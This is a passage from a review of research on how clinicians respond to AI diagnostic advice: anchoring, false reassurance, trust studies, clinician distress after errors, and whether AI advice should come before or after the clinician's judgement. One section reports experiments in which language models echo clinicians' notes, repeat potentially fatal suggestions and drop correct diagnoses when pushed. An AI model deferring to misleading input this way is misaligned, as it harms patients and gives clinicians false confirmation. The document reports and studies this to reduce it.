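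Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first figure or idea they see and adjust it too little. Suppose the radiologist sees the AI's 10% estimate before she studies the scan. She raises it because of the smoking and weight loss, but only to 25%, when she would have said 50% without the AI. She recommends another X-ray in six weeks instead of an immediate CT scan, and the diagnosis comes late.

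Confirmation bias starts from the clinician's own opinion. Suppose she first thinks of pneumonia and then sees that the AI agrees. She now takes the patient's fever as further proof and attributes the weight loss to a poor appetite during the illness. She reports pneumonia, recommends no follow-up, and feels surer than before.

Reduced search affects where a clinician looks. For example, she might study a patch because the AI marked it, then move on without checking the top of the left lung, where there is a nodule. Even if she correctly identifies the patch as cancer, she misses the nodule, and a surgeon may plan to remove a tumour that has already spread.

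A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, describes two related habits. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a highly reliable one. Functional fixedness is difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution, which a plausible AI suggestion could make worse. The change in mammography readers' gaze when the software was wrong is some direct evidence that they searched less. The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Physicians in Xu's dermatology study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, but breast radiologists in Pesapane's experiment followed wrong ratings almost equally often in either order.

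### Self-doubt and false reassurance

A clinician who was right may doubt herself when the AI disagrees, and some doubt is reasonable. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they would disagree in about 18, with the radiologist right in nine (0.9 × 0.1 × 100) and the AI right in the other nine. Her confidence should therefore fall from 90% to 50% whenever they disagree. It should fall just as far in the nine false conflicts, where she is right and the AI is wrong.

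Suppose a radiologist and an AI each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 81 cases and both wrong in one, so when the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to about 99%. In the one case where both are wrong, the AI's agreement falsely confirms her mistake. This happens more often if the two tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If both were wrong in five cases out of 100, they would be right in 85 of the 90 cases where they agreed, or 94%, and a radiologist who still felt 99% sure would be overconfident.

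*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested false confirmation with 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task on which pathologists often disagree. Two weeks later they estimated it again, this time with an AI's prediction shown. When the prediction was close to a participant's mistaken first estimate, the second estimate tended to be closer to the AI's. Some of this agreement might have occurred without the AI, because people often repeat their earlier estimates. But participants also became more confident when the AI's prediction matched their earlier judgement, which suggests that it reassured them.

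Participants worked against a timer on half of the images. Under time pressure, they relied more on the AI overall, and their reliance depended less on whether it matched their first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias by making people rely more on their existing beliefs.

Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to think aloud as they diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. Over two-thirds of the errors in their 330 diagnoses were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a physician's mistake. Physicians tended not to look for more information after the AI agreed with them. Some kept their wrong diagnosis even when the AI contradicted it, which Rosenbacke calls commitment bias. The sample is small, and having to explain each decision to an interviewer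 may have made physicians more careful than usual, or more reluctant to change their minds.

Clinicians can also feel reassured after wrong AI advice changes their minds. When the AI's advice to the 50 general practitioners in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* was misleading, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. These averages combine doctors who were wrong from the start with doctors who gave up a right answer.

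### Trust and persuasion among 223 dermatologists

Some groups of clinicians are less easily swayed. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience, mostly recruited through the German dermatologists' association. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told participants the AI was about 80% accurate, and they made its ratings wrong for five randomly chosen lesions. Participants did not learn which ratings were wrong until they had finished, so the study concerns errors that nobody had pointed out.

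| First rating and AI advice | Cases | Dermatologist right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 569 | 487 |
| Only the AI right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Both wrong | 546 | 3 |
| Total | 5,352 | 3,476 |

The dermatologists switched to the AI's correct answer in 10.0% of the cases where they had been wrong (RAIR) and kept their own correct answer in 85.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong (RSR). Their overall accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. It rose by three percentage points when the AI was right and fell by seven when the AI was wrong.

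These dermatologists doubted themselves too little. When either the dermatologist or the AI was right, but not both, it was the AI in 71% of cases, yet the dermatologists changed their rating enough to affect the result in only 11%. The scoring partly explains this low rate, because Küper and colleagues counted ratings from 41 to 60 as wrong whatever the diagnosis. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a melanoma had come much closer to the AI but was still marked wrong.

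Dermatologists who scored higher on a five-item questionnaire about trust in the AI adopted more of its correct advice but also abandoned more of their own right answers, so trust did not make them better at judging the advice. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's rating. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in how often they adopted correct advice (RAIR) and 21% in how often they kept their own right answers (RSR), but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The reported effect size for the gain in accuracy, a Cohen's *d* of 4.5, also looks like a mistake, since the same statistics imply about 0.2, a small effect.

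In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who generally trust technology trusted the AI more, and those with more years of practice trusted it less. More experienced dermatologists were harder to persuade, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, but they were no more accurate before or after receiving it. Interest in technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of hard thinking had no significant effect on trust or reliance. The study did not measure emotions, and its "psychological factors" are mostly lasting traits, so it offers little evidence of how clinicians feel after an error.

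### False alarms, frustration and extra checking

Clinicians who use AI at work complain most about false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for hospitals across the United States. Their software marked suspected bleeding on head CT scans.

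| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |
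| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |

Even an accurate tool can produce many false alarms when the condition is rare. If 5% of patients had a bleed, and the software was right about 95% of patients with a bleed and 95% of those without, half of its alerts would be false.

Almost a third of the radiologists said they second-guessed themselves, although only two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it contradicted them. A radiologist may think the software is probably wrong and still worry that she has overlooked a small bleed, because missing one could kill the patient. In written comments, radiologists described more doubt and more consultations with colleagues. Second-guessing was more common among those who did not specialise in the brain (38.1%, compared with 17.4% of specialists), but the difference could be due to chance.

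These are opinions, and Del Gaizo and colleagues did not compare them with what the radiologists did. The 6.2% figure for radiologists who admitted to looking less thoroughly may be an underestimate, since the mammography readers' eye movements changed far too little for the readers to notice. People with strong complaints may also have been more likely to respond.

Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 radiologists, radiographers and administrators in Glasgow before their hospitals introduced software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, and 14 of them again at least five months later. At first, most expected too many false alarms but said they could accept them because they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. After using the software, few found the number of false alarms acceptable.

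One radiologist asked colleagues for a second look at young patients' X-rays after the software flagged the area where the airways enter the lungs. Without the AI, the radiologist said, "I would have called it normal and just carried on." Another estimated that over 90% of the flags were insignificant but still questioned each reading, and thought this might cut a week's work from 1,500 X-rays to 1,400. Three of the seven radiologists in the second round said the software slowed them down. One found it "very frustrating" that the software could not compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. Most of the other staff noticed little or no change in their workload.

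When the software missed cancers, clinicians were more worried than irritated. "I have had several cancers I've found that it hasn't, which worried me," one radiologist said. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first because they feared blame, but with experience they soon became comfortable overruling it. Steel and colleagues knew of staff who refused to use the software, but only one of them agreed to an interview, so the study probably doesn't capture the most hostile reactions.

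Strong and colleagues also found studies in which frequent false alarms made AI output more work to review, and some in which explanations increased mental effort. There is less evidence on surprise. Pharmacists' trust fell most when the AI interrupted a correct decision with an obvious mistake. Surprise could explain this, but the pharmacists rated only their trust.

### Guilt, regret and the "second victim"

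In 2000 the physician Albert Wu introduced the term "second victim" for a clinician distressed by a medical error, with the patient as the first victim. According to *Second Victims* (2019), a guide on AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet, clinicians report shame, anger, depression and a loss of confidence, and some have symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In a survey of more than 3,000 American and Canadian physicians, 92% had been involved in an error or near miss, and 81% reported some job-related stress from it. Distress tends to be greater when the error is more serious, the patient fares worse and the clinician feels more responsible.

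Diagnostic errors can distress clinicians even when they could have done little to prevent harm. In *Regret among primary care physicians*, physicians described 29 cases in which their first diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Harm was realistically preventable in only about a third, but 27 of the 29 accounts expressed deep regret. The distress can also last. In interviews for *Obstetric sonographers' second victim experiences following diagnostic error* (2026), sonographers who had made mistakes on pregnancy scans described guilt, flashbacks and doubts about staying in the profession, and one said, "Fifteen years later . . . I still think about it."

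No published study appears to have measured second-victim distress after an error involving AI. It can only be inferred from errors that didn't involve AI, and it could be milder or worse than the distress after those errors. A doctor who followed wrong advice might feel less responsible because the software made the same mistake, but she might feel worse if she gave up a correct diagnosis to follow it. Overruling a correct warning could be hardest of all, because the record would show the warning.

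Support from colleagues may affect clinicians' distress as much as the cause of the error does. In *The second victim phenomenon in Japan*, clinicians who felt supported by colleagues reported much less distress, and those whose workplaces did not punish errors also reported less.

Some physicians expect to take the blame for an AI's mistakes. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagined a colleague trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians could absorb legal liability for errors they had little power to prevent. A JAMA Health Forum brief, reported on by Medical Economics,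 argues that this pressure could add to emotional strain and burnout, but measures neither.

### Whether emotion distorts judgement or prompts checking

Emotion can give one bad case too much influence over the next. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes research by Hemmerich and colleagues on physicians whose patient had died while they were monitoring, instead of operating on, a small aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery). The physicians operated sooner on later patients, even when this went against guidelines. One death is weak evidence of the next patient's risk, so they seem to have been trying to avoid more regret. Similarly, a radiologist who missed a cancer that the software didn't mark might start ordering scans for shadows she knows are harmless.

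Other, weaker evidence is consistent with this. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* cites a survey of 221 American physicians in which those with more regret were less inclined to think analytically. Regret may impair careful thinking, but less careful physicians may also make more decisions they regret. *Supporting obstetric sonographers following diagnostic error* reports that unresolved distress is associated with poorer performance, a higher risk of further errors, and defensive practice, in which clinicians order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* attributes defensive practice to fear of complaints and lawsuits as well as distress.

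The argument that emotion is useful applies to milder unease, which can make a clinician look again before deciding. For example, the pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty caught more of the wrong drugs. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning that the AI could be wrong made non-experts less likely to adopt its bias in a simulated medical task. But neither experiment measured emotion, so the information itself, rather than unease, may have prompted the checking.

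Unease about the current case is probably more useful than distress left over from an earlier one, because the clinician can resolve the unease by checking. A pharmacist can compare the tablets with the reference image again, but re-examining a patient cannot settle guilt about a previous one. Even mild wariness can make clinicians reject more correct advice, though, as happened with the pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty and the less trusting dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study. The dermatologists had only a picture and a score to go on, so they had little way of telling which advice to doubt.

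## Who gives the second opinion, and when

A clinician who doubts an AI's advice and cannot settle the question from the case itself can ask a colleague or a second AI for another opinion. The AI can also give the second opinion, after the clinician has made a judgement. An extra opinion is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first opinion's errors. In experiments, physicians followed wrong advice about equally often whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. The order in which the clinician and the AI gave their opinions mattered more, though its effect was not always in the same direction.

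### Why independent errors matter

Suppose two readers each misread 10% of scans. If their errors are independent, the second reader misreads 10% of the scans that the first got wrong, so both are wrong on only 1% of all scans. If they always misread the same scans, both are wrong on 10%, and the second reading catches nothing. Most pairs of readers fall somewhere between. For two readers with the same error rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their errors:

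share of scans that both misread = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two readers each misread 10% of scans and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will misread the same 5.5% of scans. In 100 scans, the second reader would catch four or five of the first reader's ten errors, compared with nine if the errors were independent.

When two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A third reader can break the tie. If all three err independently on 10% of scans, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. A clinic could instead act whenever either of two readers reports disease. If each reader independently missed 10% of cancers, that rule would reduce missed cancers to 1%. But if each also independently raised a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients, 19% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm.

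Clinicians seldom err independently, because they learn from similar teachers and share blind spots. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, some novices had an AI's input during training, some during practice, some during both and some not at all. The researchers then used the individual answers to simulate panels of two readers, with a third who decided the diagnosis when the two disagreed.

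Novices without AI were right in 68% of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right in about 76%, but the simulated panels fell about six points short of that. Novices who had AI input in both training and practice were right in 81% of cases, and their panels fell only two points short of the accuracy expected from independent errors.

Participants who used the same AI in training and practice made errors that were less alike than those of participants without AI. When a participant in the group without AI made an error, 47% of the others had made it too, although participants were wrong in only 32% of cases overall. In the AI group, 21% of the others had made the same error and the overall error rate was 19%, so the errors were close to independent. This is probably because these novices rejected the AI's advice in about two-thirds of the cases where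 it was wrong, so they did not all repeat its mistakes.

AI input given only during training had a less favourable effect. It raised individual accuracy to 71%, but the panels' shortfall grew slightly, to seven points. The participants were novices using one AI system, and the simulated panels never discussed a case.

The more readily two clinicians follow the same AI tool, the more often they would both make its mistakes. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in 80% of cases where the suggestion was wrong. Two such radiologists using the same tool would both be wrong in about 64% of those cases, even if their errors were otherwise independent. If a hospital gives both readers the same software, the second reader therefore catches fewer errors than one would expect from their separate accuracy figures.

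A colleague can also lose independence by reading the first opinion. In a UCLA study of pathologists giving second opinions, knowing the first pathologist's diagnosis swayed their evaluations and sometimes made them less accurate, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*. Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm, reports the same pattern among pathologists who said the first diagnosis had not influenced them at all. Asking second readers whether they formed their own view is therefore a poor check. Withholding the first diagnosis until they have recorded their own would work better, although pathologists generally prefer to see it.

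### Whether the adviser is a person or an AI

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians treat the same advice differently when they think an AI produced it. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight cases from a chest X-ray, a short patient history and a piece of advice. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

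Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as AI-generated. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label. Both groups rated wrong advice lower than correct advice, by 1.0 point among radiologists and 0.4 among the others.

The accuracy of the advice had a large effect on diagnoses in both groups, but the label had no significant effect. Radiologists did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 37.5% better. On the two cases with wrong advice, 27.5% of radiologists were wrong both times and 28.3% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 41.7% were wrong both times and 17.3% were right both times. Overall, radiologists misdiagnosed about half of these cases, and the other physicians misdiagnosed about 62%.

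Radiologists' lower opinion of AI therefore did not protect them from errors attributed to it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect the radiologists' real attitudes. Two cases with wrong advice are too few to classify any one physician as easily misled. Like Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the study did not include unaided diagnoses for comparison.

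Using identical advice under two labels isolates the effect of the label, but it also removes the differences between the errors that AI and human advisers make. An AI may fail on a faint artefact that a radiologist would ignore, and a radiologist may overlook a small nodule at the end of a long shift. These differences could make an AI a useful second reader. The physicians also could not question the adviser, and they saw the advice before making any judgement, whereas they would usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague.

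A smaller experiment with a real AI had a similar result. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, with advice that the researchers attributed to a person or an AI. The dermatologists used both about equally, while lay people judging art in the same study used advice more when they thought it came from an AI. But the human adviser was a stranger, and a dermatologist might give more weight to a colleague whose record she knows.

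In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people received a recommendation from an AI and then a second opinion attributed either to human peers or to another AI. Participants were influenced by whether the second opinion agreed with the first AI, but its attributed source made little difference. The second opinion made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right. These participants do not appear to have been clinicians, but the uncertainty display had a similar effect on pharmacists.

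Patients may respond to the source of advice more than clinicians do. In *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025) gave 339 participants recommendations from a physician and an AI about whether to have a biopsy after a screening mammogram. The two recommendations either matched or conflicted.

| Physician's advice | AI's advice | Participants who chose a biopsy |
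|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | 99% |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | 97% |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | 66% |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | 25% |

*The paper's abstract says that 97% followed the physician in a conflict. That is compatible with the 66% who followed the AI only if the 97% refers to cases where the physician recommended the biopsy.*

A physician's recommendation for a biopsy raised the share of participants choosing one by 72 percentage points, and an AI's raised it by 41, compared with when both advised against it. Participants trusted physicians more, but they were also reluctant to ignore any warning of cancer. Most in effect treated a warning from either adviser as enough, which reduces missed cancers but exposes patients to false alarms from both. Detjen and colleagues warn that this could lead to unnecessary procedures. It also puts pressure on the physician, who may be right to advise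 against a biopsy but then has to explain that to a patient who has seen the AI's warning. The scenario was hypothetical, and some participants might have been more hesitant about a real biopsy.

### AI advice before or after the clinician's judgement

Clinicians who form a judgement before seeing the AI's advice do so independently, but they may then be unwilling to change it. Those who see the advice first may use it more but search less for themselves.

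*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving clinicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. It included 70 American clinicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, listing possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers used a long prompt to instruct GPT-4 to act as a collaborator. The 27 clinicians in the AI-first group saw its analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system and then revised or kept them.

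The system also produced a synthesis in the form of a table, which listed each diagnosis, whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it, and evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw the table automatically, and the AI-first group could ask for it. Clinicians could then discuss the case with the AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
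| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both AI groups did significantly better than clinicians with ordinary sources, but the overall difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Neither group did better than the AI alone.

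The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's analysis, so their improvement may partly reflect a second look at the case. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). In 11 of those 12, the score fell by only one point out of four. The trial does not show how often such a change would harm a patient.

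The synthesis may have helped clinicians see where they and the AI differed, but the trial had no group without it, and the system failed to display it in 10% of the AI-second cases. Everett and colleagues compare their result with the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 made almost no difference on the same cases. They attribute the improvement to the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in the earlier trial. But their clinicians were also more familiar with AI, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

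Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that showing radiologists the AI's output from the start, rather than after they had made a provisional diagnosis, increased their agreement with it, whether it was right or wrong. They studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet care company Mars, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. The majority view among at least ten other radiologists determined the right answers. The first two rows of the table cover only the findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree most.

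| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding that the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Rated the AI useful | 36% of X-rays | 17% of X-rays |

If these differences in accuracy are real, the AI-first order raises accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. The AI in the study was right on 94% of all findings. With 19 participants, the experiment was too small to measure such differences reliably. For critical findings, which require immediate care, the order had little effect on how often radiologists reported what the AI had flagged (67% and 65%).

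The radiologists who answered first rarely used the AI's second opinion. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's view, which could have broken the tie. For critical findings that they had reported but the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, versus 22% in the AI-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the effort of reopening a finished case may have discouraged them from acting on disagreements. Requiring a provisional answer did not slow the work, perhaps because these radiologists spent so little time on the AI's output.

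By contrast, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians were most accurate, and their confidence best matched their accuracy, when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis. Other physicians received the advice alongside the patient's information or received none, and those with none did worst on both measures. All the physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

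The results may conflict partly because the physicians had an explanation to examine, while the veterinary radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score for each finding. The method may also matter, since physicians who have to think aloud cannot skip past advice they disagree with as easily as radiologists checking 33 boxes for an X-ray can. If that is why the results differ, showing the AI's advice second works only when clinicians have a reason to reconsider and enough time to do so.

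The difficulty of the case may also matter. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Showing them the AI's advice after they had decided helped with cases of medium difficulty but could reduce performance on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, since a late contradiction can feel like a challenge to an expert's authority. Showing the advice from the start provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases. Similarly, pharmacists' trust changed most when the AI interrupted a decision they had already made.

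*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on showing clinicians the AI's advice after they have given their own answer. More than 300 medical professionals took part in simulations of six diagnostic tasks, including reading knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays and heart tracings. After they saw the advice, their average accuracy rose by only two percentage points and their confidence by three points on a standardised scale. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%.

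Cabitza and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which clinicians accept wrong advice, from disuse, in which they reject advice that would have helped. They found that disuse was more common and reduced accuracy more, and they attribute it to self-anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's own first answer. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study behaved the same way. But answering first does not always lead to disuse. Physicians who used Chanda and colleagues' system also answered first but adopted most of its useful corrections, perhaps because it cited sources.

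Cabitza and colleagues propose that developers, hospitals and regulators measure appropriate reliance directly. A developer could use the resulting score to compare two screen designs, and a hospital could use it to learn whether its staff mostly need encouragement to reconsider or a warning against deferring. The researchers validated the measure, but their simulations did not test whether using it in training or regulation would improve reliance.

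When an AI is usually more accurate than its users, showing its answer first tends to bring their answers closer to its own, which raises the average score. But it also removes the clinician's independent judgement, which is the best chance of catching the AI's errors. Showing the AI's answer second preserves that judgement, but the clinician has to be willing to revise it. The order does not always affect errors, as Pesapane and colleagues' experiment showed.

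### When the AI sees the clinician's answer first

An image-reading AI analyses only the scan, so a radiologist's opinion cannot affect its output. A language model also processes any suspected diagnosis the clinician types. If a physician describes a case, says she thinks it is pneumonia and asks for a second opinion, the model may simply repeat her own opinion.

Everett and colleagues found signs in their trial that the clinician's answers influenced the AI's, even though the prompt told the AI to disregard them and make its own analysis. In 29 cases from each group, they checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's. It did in 3% of cases when the AI had worked alone and in 48% when it had seen the clinician's answers. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

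This overlap makes the AI's agreement less informative. In the earlier example of independent readers with 10% error rates, the second reader contradicts nine of the first reader's ten errors. An AI that repeated the clinician's answer in half of cases would contradict only four or five and falsely confirm the rest. The synthesis table would not show this problem, because it would list a copied diagnosis as one that the clinician and the AI had both proposed.

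Some of the same researchers tested the effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 versions of eight language models. The versions differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each version analysed the case without notes, then with notes from an expert clinician, and then with misleading notes. The expert notes listed the correct diagnosis among several others. The misleading notes left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to make its own analysis.

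With the expert notes, the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often, but the model could achieve this gain by copying the expert's list, so the figure overstates how much its reasoning improved. With the misleading notes, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, with a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

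The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the misleading next steps that expert clinicians had graded as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. A clinician who proposed such a step and then saw it in the AI's plan would probably take it as confirmation.

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician dispute each model's diagnosis, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong and for a plausible but wrong one if the model had been right.

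| Model | Was wrong and accepted the correct diagnosis | Was right and accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The first column is the machine equivalent of RAIR, and the second is the equivalent of 1 − RSR. Like clinicians, models face a trade-off between accepting valid corrections and resisting misleading ones. GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so a clinician could learn little from persuading it. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was much harder to mislead but also rejected most valid corrections. Higher reasoning settings made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer but no better at judging which arguments were sound.

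No clinicians took part in these simulations, and the researchers wrote the misleading notes to be wrong throughout, whereas a real clinician's notes usually mix good and bad ideas. However, when Lopez and colleagues reanalysed the cases from the earlier trial with GPT-4o, giving the model the clinicians' answers raised the share of runs with at least three shared diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The wide differences between models suggest that hospitals should test each one before relying on it for a second opinion.

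Telling the model that the clinician was unsure reduced the effect of misleading notes. The researchers tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the notes. The models recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading notes had made them miss, and they still benefited from expert notes. They also repeated fewer of the less harmful suggestions. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the suggestions that could cause severe harm or death, and one of the tested prompts made it repeat more of the potentially fatal ones.

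Another remedy is to run the same case many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 versions, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. This works because models often repeat a bad suggestion in some runs but not in others. It would not remove an error that a model makes every time, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

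Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use highly agreeable models ask for the AI's analysis before they share their own. This keeps the clinician's opinion from influencing the AI's, but clinicians who read the analysis straight away may be influenced by it. A hospital could prevent both problems by giving the AI only the facts of the case and hiding its answer until the clinician had recorded a diagnosis. The synthesis would then compare two independent opinions. Neither team tested this arrangement with a language model, and the veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers suggests that some clinicians would still ignore the result.

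A hospital might also ask several AI advisers to confer. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models write second opinions on published cases. In each test, one model played several medical specialists, who gave separate opinions and then produced a joint report. An AI judge calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the joint reports higher than the leading specialist's first opinion on all five criteria applied to both, including factual grounding and coherence. But Bokov and colleagues do not treat consensus as proof of quality, and they cite research in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When one model plays every specialist, the opinions can also share the same errors, so their agreement may add little evidence that they are correct.

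## Whether expert sign-off restores trust

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an expert's approval restores clinicians' trust in a decision aid after they have seen it fail. The case for sign-off therefore rests on an argument about how much an approval should be worth, supported only by indirect evidence. An approval's worth depends on how many of the tool's errors the reviewer catches, and a reviewer who is swayed by the tool would catch few.

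### What the expert approves

Sign-off can mean approving a single output. For example, an AI drafts a report on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist checks it against the image, corrects it if necessary and signs it. Her signature applies only to that report, and the tool may still be wrong about the next patient.

A hospital can also approve a tool for local use. A committee might test the tool on 200 past cases with known answers and let staff use it if it does well enough. If it gets 20 wrong, its error rate on similar patients is probably between about 7% and 15%. Clinicians then know roughly how often to expect an error, but not which outputs to doubt.

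Endorsement by a respected colleague is less formal than expert sign-off. Some hospitals appoint a clinical champion, a staff member who encourages and helps others to use a new tool. A champion who has compared the tool's answers with final diagnoses for six months can share that evidence, but another may simply like the tool, and colleagues may not be able to tell whether an endorsement is based on evidence.

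### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that sign-off should restore trust after an error has four steps:

1. The expert checks the output independently of the tool.
2. The expert notices most of the errors.
3. Approved outputs are therefore wrong less often than unchecked ones.
4. Clinicians learn this and trust the tool more.

How much a reviewer lowers the error rate among approved outputs depends mainly on the share of errors they catch. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. If the reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the 900 correct outputs, 855 correct outputs are approved.

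| Reviewer | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
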